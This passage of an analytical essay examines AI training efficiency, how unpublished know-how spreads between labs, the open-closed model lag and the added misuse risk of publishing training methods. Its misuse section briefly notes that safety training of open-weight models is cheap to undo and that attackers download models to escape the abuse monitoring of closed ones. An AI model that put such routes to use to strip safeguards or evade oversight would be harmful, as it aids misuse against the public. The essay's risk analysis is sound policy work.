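### Efficiency and secrecy

Good data, skilled engineers and access to stronger models can all raise a developer effect whether or not the company explains what it did, so the effect doesn't measure secrecy. Nvidia has the highest effect in the study, and it publishes a good deal about its models and much of their training data. Microsoft's effect is almost as high. Its best-known models from those years, the small Phi family, came with papers that described the approach, which relied partly on text written by OpenAI's models. Some of Microsoft's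 apparent efficiency therefore comes from OpenAI's computing, which the formula doesn't count.

A reader could know all this about Phi and still struggle to match it, because the papers explained why Microsoft used textbook-like material but didn't supply most of that material. Mertens and colleagues call the developer effect "secret sauce", but the effect would be the same size if all the methods behind it were public but hard to carry out.

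The comparison group could have the opposite effect, making the table understate how far behind a team starting from nothing would be. The researchers found training-data figures for 211 base models, which underlie 770 models on the leaderboard. Many of the small developers were presumably fine-tuning other people's weights, including those of the major developers, so they had already inherited much of the know-how the study was meant to measure.

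The developer effects are still useful. Their sizes are similar whether the researchers measure time by quarter or as a continuous trend, so they don't come just from some companies releasing models later than others. They show that training compute is a poor guide to how good a company's models will be, but not how much a rival would gain if the company published everything it knew.

### Anthropic's account of its own models

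Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave nearly the opposite account of the frontier in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without exceeding that amount in any one run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that outsiders tend to overestimate the company's training compute and that many of the models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

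Anthropic had a reason to make this point, since it was arguing over how to limit AI development and wants lower compute thresholds in law. But it has access to its own records, so its statement is more direct evidence than an outsider's guess. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the ceiling includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. In reply, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute behind closed models, notes that because Anthropic said "most", the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in pretraining, and now considers a quarter of that plausible.

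An error like this would make the Mertens study underestimate how much compute Anthropic's know-how saves. If Anthropic's models used a quarter of the compute listed in the data, its compute factor would be four times as high, other things being equal. Nesov's correction concerns later models, so it can't simply be applied to the study, but overestimating any closed developer's compute would bias the result in the same direction.

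The two accounts also cover different periods and different kinds of training. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, and they left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they couldn't measure the computing such models use while answering. When they included these models, frontier progress appeared less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning. Excluding reasoning models therefore leaves out much of that change.

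机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. They scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than any of them but scored only 137. Mertens and colleagues ended their comparison with GPT-4.5, which was unusually dependent on pretraining, and left out o1, which came out earlier and scored higher on this index.

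Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's spending supports this view. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between about $120 million and $560 million, or 1 to 6 per cent of that quarter's spending. Most of the rest presumably went on serving customers and on research, but the total doesn't separate the two.

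Anthropic may therefore need enormous computing power to discover an efficient recipe but relatively little to carry it out. Mertens and colleagues' broader conclusion, that nobody can lead for long without plenty of compute, would still hold. Their claim that bigger runs drive frontier progress fits 2023 and 2024 better than 2026. They still disagree with Kaplan about what happens if the growth of compute slows. They expect frontier progress to slow with it, whereas Kaplan expects better methods to contribute more.

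Neither account shows how much compute Anthropic's secrets save. Kaplan gives a ceiling for compute but doesn't break down the gains, and "algorithmic progress" can include ideas that every laboratory already knows. Anthropic does behave as though its private knowledge is valuable. When outside evaluators examined how much AI was speeding up its research, the company removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

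### Yearly gains in efficiency

Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year, mostly because people measure different things. Ho and colleagues first estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain a year. According to MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, they used more than 200 language models dating back to 2012 and found that scale had mattered more than algorithms. Mertens and colleagues later found the same. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. Shared progress in the Mertens study was 7.5-fold between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

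Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress makes training four times as efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, objects that some of this may be double counting. If a company buys more chips and its engineers recover the efficiency lost in connecting them, Amodei might count that as algorithmic progress, even though the company has only got the full benefit of the chips it bought. The essayist, who admits to having no experience of training language models, thinks that changes to the learning method itself, apart from the transformer and one correction to its settings, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or less than about 1.3-fold a year.

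Much of the measured progress came from public innovations. In *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested innovations individually and extrapolated the results to a training run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Two of them accounted for 91 per cent of the gains. One replaced LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers. The other changed how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens. A 2020 paper led by Kaplan had recommended very large models with relatively little data, and in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that smaller models with more data did better. Both innovations are public, and everything else the team tested together contributed a gain of less than tenfold.

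The benefits of these two innovations grow with the size of the training run. This has led to a dispute over whether yearly rates of algorithmic progress measure new ideas or larger runs. If a company adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only added chips, its measured advantage over the old design would keep growing. A statistician could record this as steady algorithmic progress even though the company had found no new ideas.

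Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks it has little effect on the numbers companies use internally. He thinks they probably measure progress every few months, which leaves little time for larger runs to inflate the gain from a new method. In his invented example, where the gap is a full year, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match that model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. If the company tests the new methods at the previous year's smaller scale, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains and guesses that companies calculate them the first way. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the matter, which they haven't done.

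Know-how is more valuable to an outsider with little computing power when a technique's benefits appear only at large scale. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, appeared in 2019. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, and its benefits weren't obvious until models grew. A team that can afford only small experiments might test a similar idea today and reject it. To learn that the idea works in large models, the team would need either a large cluster or someone who has used one.

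Better data may account for more of the progress than better algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues this from experience in the field, and *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tests it. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, public knowledge and public data together made training 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year.

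Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, hundreds of thousands of times less than the pretraining of MAI-Thinking-1, and they judged the models on fairly easy questions, so methods that help only large models would barely show up in their results. But the result fits the pattern of disclosure. Developers describe their architecture much more readily than they release their data, which makes sense if data is worth three times as much as the model recipe.

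The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 offers a rough check. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a plausible split: sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips and eightfold from data. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show that a saving this large can come from several smaller improvements, without any single major secret.

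The highest estimate, for followers, comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which examines how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A critic in the discussion objects that the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A later team can beat such a model with far less compute without being nearly sixty times as efficient as the previous year's most efficient developer. But a follower who only wants the capability still benefits from this reduction, whatever the reason the first developer used so much compute.

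### The cost of finding out what works

Compute factors compare finished models, so they leave out the experiments that led to those models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went to the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

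Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those amounts with the estimated cost of training each company's released models, allowing three months between the spending and the release.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---:|---:|
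| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A follower that could skip everything except the final runs would need about a tenth of OpenAI's budget, a little under a quarter of MiniMax's or an eighth of Z.ai's. On these figures, complete knowledge could save at most the rest, and the real saving would be smaller. A follower would still have to generate synthetic data unless somebody released it, and a recipe tuned for one company's chips needs new tests on another's. Some of the money also went on research for future models. The shares don't translate directly into FLOP, because chips tend to stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

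Followers should in theory spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share may also be higher because of its video models. Denain and Wu estimate that training one of them, Hailuo 02, cost $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the training costs of the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent. Denain and Wu don't claim to show how much followers save in practice, and three companies are too few to show it.

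The cost of learning a single lesson is easier to estimate. Microsoft's team learned not to rely on small models when choosing data after two large runs with different data mixtures. Those runs used about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which comes to between $7 million and $31 million on the same assumptions about chips and prices. Anyone who reads Microsoft's report can learn this without repeating the runs, but still has to find out which of their own data sources will give misleading results in small models.

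## How quickly does unpublished know-how spread?

A secret about training is worth money only while rivals lack it. Rivals can rediscover it, hear about it, infer it from a model's behaviour, train on the model's outputs, steal the documents or hire the people who know it. Most of these routes leave few records. The best-documented case, reasoning models, suggests that a strong team can reproduce a major advance within a few months once it knows the advance is possible.

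### Staff who change employers

Anthropic is a clear example of know-how spreading when people change employers. Its founders, who started the company in 2021, were former OpenAI researchers, including Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and several of his co-authors. They already knew a great deal about training large models without needing OpenAI's files.

Companies have tried to stop such transfers in court. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in February 2026 and an amended one on 15 June, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The amended complaint concerned a presentation that Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, gave while OpenAI was recruiting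 him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, which Li understood, and that it wanted to know how xAI had built Grok 4.

Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that a ruling for xAI could make any of them liable for asking. She dismissed the suit with prejudice, so xAI can't file it again. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. In June xAI was still suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

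The suit shows why leaks through hiring are hard to prove, though it doesn't document one. An engineer can explain which problems took up the past year without mentioning any settings, and an interviewer who works on the same problems may learn a lot from that.

Hiring probably helps rich developers more than poor ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts pay for junior researchers at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American companies still pay about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies, such as France's Mistral, but others move the opposite way, especially from universities with few chips to companies with many.

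### Informal talk

Jordan Schneider devoted part of an episode of his ChinaTalk podcast to how the leading laboratories' "secret sauce" ends up in newsletters. A footnote in an Epoch AI essay gives an example, citing a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning technique within about two weeks of the announcement of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

The claim took more than a year and a half to appear in that newsletter and included no technical detail. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have confirmed it. But a competitor who heard the same rumour in 2024 would have learned that the technique was probably simple, which is a good reason to assign people to it immediately.

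### Independent rediscovery

A case from biology shows how far a team can get with only an outline of a rival's system. In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Outsiders knew roughly how its network was organised, but not its exact architecture or the error measure and new techniques used to train it. A small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months and published it on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper.

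RoseTTAFold performed well, but not as well as AlphaFold 2. On proteins from a 2020 competition, its average score for matching the true shape was about 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI's reading of the published charts. The ten-point gap roughly indicates how much the unpublished details improved accuracy, although other differences between the systems may have contributed.

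Epoch AI attributes such quick imitation partly to a "four minute mile" effect, in which other laboratories learn from one laboratory's success that the goal is reachable and put real effort into it. Chips were also a smaller obstacle than they are for language models. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, roughly a two-thousandth of the pretraining compute for MAI-Thinking-1.

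### Inference from a model's behaviour

Anyone can learn something about a closed model by using it. For example, smaller models generally answer faster, and Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they may have several times fewer parameters than their full-sized counterparts.

Researchers also use "slop forensics", in which they compare the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often and arrange the models in a family tree based on the similarities. One tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on text by OpenAI's models to text by Google's Gemini. Epoch AI's essayist isn't sure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on text from DeepSeek's models. Two models could also share phrases because their developers collected the same AI-written web pages.

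A competitor can use these methods to guess a model's size or some of its training data, but not to find out the learning rate, the rules for filtering web pages or which experiments failed.

### Distillation

Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities without the know-how that produced them. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that February in a memo to a US House committee.

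According to Epoch AI, MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each was 10,000 tokens long, as Lambert suggests, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek transferred R1's reasoning to smaller models using only about 4 billion tokens (800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each).

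Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and both have an interest in how Washington treats Chinese developers. Anthropic is well placed to count the requests that reached its service, but it can't tell from its logs what an accused company did with the answers. Developers also query each other's models just to compare them with their own.

DeepSeek's openly distilled models are better evidence of what the technique can do. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a school mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 72.6 per cent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9. On MATH, an easier test, the smallest model scored 83.9 per cent against R1's 97.3. A follower that cares about one narrow skill can therefore save much more than one that wants a good general model.

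According to a guess in an Epoch AI essay, distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but probably not a tenfold one. Closed developers can also reserve their strongest models for selected customers. A model that has to reason across many kinds of tasks usually needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts, so a developer trying to catch up still has to build practice problems and training software.

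### Theft

The most prominent criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company. Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

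Police arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On 20 August a federal judge overturned part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting Ding of espionage but upholding the theft conviction (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and did not think the evidence proved that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

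Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the US government imposed sanctions on his company and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups. Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in any of the five.

The surviving conviction establishes that Ding took secrets, but not that anyone used them to train a better model. A thief can copy written know-how very quickly, since thousands of pages fit on a laptop. But Ding said in his own pitch that he still had to modify the technology, and building a supercomputer also requires chips, money and engineers.

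### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before answering, and that results improved with more training and more time to reason. It withheld the details of the training method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 announcement, it published R1, with the weights and a paper on how it had used a program to score groups of the model's attempts. Several other laboratories followed within months, and Epoch AI notes that some used several times less training compute. Epoch estimates that R1 used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1 ten times as much, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

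OpenAI revealed that the idea worked and roughly what kind of training it used, and just over four months later a company without access to its code had a comparable model. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how long a secret lasts.

The 130 days are still a poor measure of the time DeepSeek needed, because nobody outside the two companies knows when either started. OpenAI must have finished o1 some time before announcing it. DeepSeek had published its group-scoring method in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, so it had an important part of R1's recipe seven months before o1 appeared. It may have needed the announcement only as a reason to try the method on a larger scale.

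Outsiders also cannot tell whether DeepSeek rediscovered OpenAI's method or found a different one that worked about as well. The difference hardly matters to a competitor, but if several methods work, a secret one can lose its value without leaking.

Distillation is another possible explanation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web data used to train its base model probably included AI-written text. Since OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, DeepSeek couldn't have collected it from ordinary users' conversations. Text from older OpenAI models could still have made the base model easier to train.

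If the rumour is true, months can pass between a lab learning a technique and releasing a model that uses it. Anthropic would have known the technique by late September 2024, two weeks after o1's announcement, but it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, five months later and a month after R1. Someone judging by release dates would have concluded that DeepSeek learned the technique first.

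### How far behind open-weight models are

The open–closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI measures the lag on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and averages it over several months. Mozilla compares models by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time in METR's tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, another combined measure, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

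Two groups have measured hacking ability separately. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the institute's own tests.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months |
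| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

Mozilla gets its 4.4 months from a fit to METR's data. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of that size implies that the best closed models handle tasks

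2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open-weight ones do.

Mozilla also finds that open-weight models double their task length every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch AI's averages don't show the gap closing. Its *Open-weight models* lists an estimated average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. But in cybersecurity, AISI finds that the lag, which was between six and ten months through most of 2025, has since narrowed.

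These figures are approximate. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, runs from 148 to 159 points. That range includes Epoch's estimate of 158 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. Averaging over several models reduces this uncertainty.

Raschka's figures also depend on the day he calculates them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although its score had not changed. Ergo had been out for only two days by then, so almost all of its six-month lag was already there at release. If each model is measured on its release day, Ergo's lag is 111 days longer than Kimi's, instead of 84.

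The lag between closed and open models can be very different when measured forward from a closed model rather than back from an open one. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, instead measured how long open-weight models took to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests typical of that period. The first to do so was the same Llama model, 16 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo's release. Both results can be right, since Llama 3.1 overtook several generations of closed models at once.

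### Why the lag is not the life of a secret

A lag of three or four months could occur whether secrets leak immediately or never. If a rival learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release and began training at once, it would still be three months behind if the run took three months, as Epoch AI assumes in its example. A rival could also match the model's score with a different method, without ever learning the secrets.

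The lag also depends on things other than the spread of know-how. Distillation shortens it without passing on any know-how. Tuning a model to the kinds of question that appear in public tests also shortens it, though a model tuned this way may be further behind in ordinary use than on those tests. A shortage of chips lengthens the lag even for a developer that knows exactly what to do. Closed developers may also reach a score in private months before they release a model, as Raschka points out, so the true lag may be longer.

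The lag between closed and open-weight models also depends on which companies choose to release weights. Alibaba knows how to train its best models but keeps them closed, and Meta has changed its mind about whether to release its own. If Google published the weights of its best Gemini model, the lag would shrink to almost nothing, even though other developers wouldn't have learned how Google trained it.

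Amazon can recruit from the leading American laboratories far more easily than Moonshot can, and it has many more chips, yet on 3 December Amazon's best open-weight model was twice as far behind as Moonshot's. If the lag mainly reflected how quickly secrets spread, Amazon would probably have been ahead of Moonshot.

### Catching up with less computing power

In its essay, Epoch AI also asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up by using it more efficiently. Some developers do face a gap that large. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

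Whether the spread of a technique helps a follower catch up depends on whether the technique helps the follower more than the leader. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower and discovers a technique that makes training three times as efficient. Its effective advantage in computing power grows to thirtyfold. When the technique leaks, that advantage falls back to tenfold, because the follower still has only a tenth as many chips. A technique that works better in larger training runs, as the transformer does, can leave the leader further ahead than before the technique existed, even after everyone has it.

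Know-how also spreads in both directions. The large laboratories read academic papers and study open-weight releases, so they can adopt DeepSeek's inventions as easily as DeepSeek can adopt theirs. Epoch AI's essayist also doubts that followers will invent new methods faster than the leaders, because the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Distillation is the exception, since it helps followers much more than the companies whose models they copy. Overall, the essayist guesses that compute-poor developers probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute, though another breakthrough as large as reasoning models might change that.

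The measured lags are surprisingly short for a gap that large. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer with a tenth of the compute and no prospect of more would need

log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

to reach the leader's present level through shared progress alone. The measured lags are three to seven months. Part of the explanation may be that developers differ less in the size of their final training runs than in their total budgets. Distillation and tuning to tests probably account for some of the rest.

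Eight months after the essay, Kaplan said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This makes leaks look more serious than Epoch AI suggested. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, about a seventeenth of that ceiling. A company that can already afford such a run might reach the present frontier with a few more doublings of compute if it had the recipe. To stay there, it would need either the next recipe or enough chips to discover its own.

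## Does explaining training in public make misuse easier?

Public accounts of training help rivals catch up, and they could also help people who want a language model for fraud, hacking or worse. But most of those people don't need to train a model, because they can download one. A general account of how to train a frontier model therefore seems to add little to the danger today. The risk from accounts of narrow techniques is harder to dismiss, because people can apply those techniques to model weights they already have.

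### Marginal risk

The risk that a release adds is usually called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which open-weight models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that of closed models or older technology, such as web search. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds very little risk, however alarming the facts are.

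Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating how much risk open-weight models add. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open-weight models. The remaining steps are to present evidence of added risk, assess how easy it is to defend against, and state the assumptions behind the analysis. Six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left at least one step incomplete. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent.

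The baseline also moves as better models come out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with what people could already use. It adds that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm will follow, because users may later fine-tune the model.

Kapoor and colleagues' test for releasing weights also works for explanations of training. The baseline for a new technical report includes all earlier papers, code and courses, and every model that anyone can download. The report's marginal risk is the extra harm people could do by reading it, beyond what that baseline already allows. Some worries about weights apply equally to a report, since nobody can recall it and its authors can't see what readers do with it. The large difference is that a reader still has to train the model.

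### What it costs to act on an explanation

The main pretraining run for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, close to what Microsoft seems to have got from its own. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the run takes

6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 4.4 million chip-hours.

In August 2026 the Puro-2B team put the rent of an H200, a common data-centre chip, at about $4 an hour. The run would cost $17.5 million at that price, or $8.8 million at the $2 an hour that the Olmo 3 team assumed for the slightly older H100. The run would take about 23 days on 8,000 chips. Kapoor and colleagues did the same calculation for Meta's older Llama 2 family, at February 2024 prices, and got around $6 million.

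This is the price of one successful pretraining run. It excludes mid-training, reinforcement learning, failed runs, the experiments used to develop the recipe, purchases of data and human judgements, and wages. In Denain and Wu's figures for three companies, final runs took about 10 to 23 per cent of research computing. If the same shares applied here, the full computing bill would be roughly $40 million to $180 million. An excellent explanation could save a reader some of the spending beyond the final run, but the reader would still have to pay for that run and find someone willing to rent out thousands of connected chips.

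Modifying a model that already exists is much cheaper. The table compares the pretraining run with two ordinary, harmless fine-tuning jobs from earlier sections.

| Job | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 to $4 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretraining a model like MAI-Thinking-1 | 4.4 million | $8.8–17.5 million |
| One trial fine-tuning run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 | 9,216 | $18,000–37,000 |
| One agent's attempt to improve a small model in PostTrainBench | 10 | $20–40 |

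The largest open-weight models cost more to modify than these. But even if fine-tuning one of them cost a hundred times as much as the Olmo trial, it would still cost only about a fifth as much as the pretraining run. Undoing a model's safety training may not require that much fine-tuning. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open-weight model to comply with harmful requests.

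### Individuals, criminals, companies and states

Money is only one of the obstacles to misuse, and the obstacles differ from person to person. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a piece of knowledge but can't discover it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new insight mainly helps strong teams that had nearly found it, code helps weaker teams, and weights help anyone who can't afford the training. By this reasoning, a detailed account of frontier training is most useful to people who already have engineers and chips.

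An individual acting alone usually has neither. Public courses can take them as far as training a model like GPT-2, but a better course wouldn't provide the $9 million they lack. Downloading an open-weight model is far easier than training one. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates the Chinese company's open-weight model as level with GPT-5.2, then about seven months old, in general ability and with Claude Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking ability. Users of such a model can remove its safety controls and run it without a commercial provider, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out. Instructions for fine-tuning are a partial exception, because an individual can afford to follow them, but AI agents can already do routine fine-tuning of small models without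 a guide.

Some criminal groups could pay for the pretraining run. In October 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals while it dealt with a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Such a group probably lacks a team of training engineers and a way to rent a large cluster without attracting attention. A clear recipe would help with the lack of engineers, but not with renting the cluster. After months of work, the group's model might be no better than a free one.

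Privacy is a better reason for criminals to want their own model. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models because dedicated teams watch for abuse and block it. Attackers can avoid this monitoring immediately by downloading a model. Saxe also thinks that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation by traditional means. If so, even having a model's weights changes little for the best attackers and matters more to less capable ones.

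A well-funded company gets the most from an explanation. It can rent the chips and recruit the staff, but it doesn't know which methods are worth paying to try. Microsoft built its reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's paper. A company may still prefer to download a model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Few such companies want to hurt anyone, so the danger is indirect. One of them might use public methods to train a strong model and then release the weights with poor safeguards, so that individuals and criminal groups could use it too. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their reasoning also applies to carelessness of this kind. This seems the most plausible way for a general explanation to lead to misuse, and it depends on someone deciding to release the weights.

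Public explanations of training don't help all states equally. A state with leading laboratories can discover the methods itself, hire people who know them or send spies, so a published account saves it some time at most. A shortage of chips may limit such a state more than a lack of know-how. Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. But open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have a measured lag of three to seven months, which suggests that the shortage matters less than he thinks.

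A rich state without such laboratories is closer to the Goldilocks zone. If it wants a tool for propaganda or hacking this year, it can download one. If it doesn't trust foreign weights, or expects other countries to stop releasing them, it has a reason to train its own, and a good explanation would save it real money and time. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication only by the most capable states, which it is unlikely to affect much. Of the four, a state like this is the most plausible case of a general explanation directly adding risk.

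### The dispute over GLM-5.3

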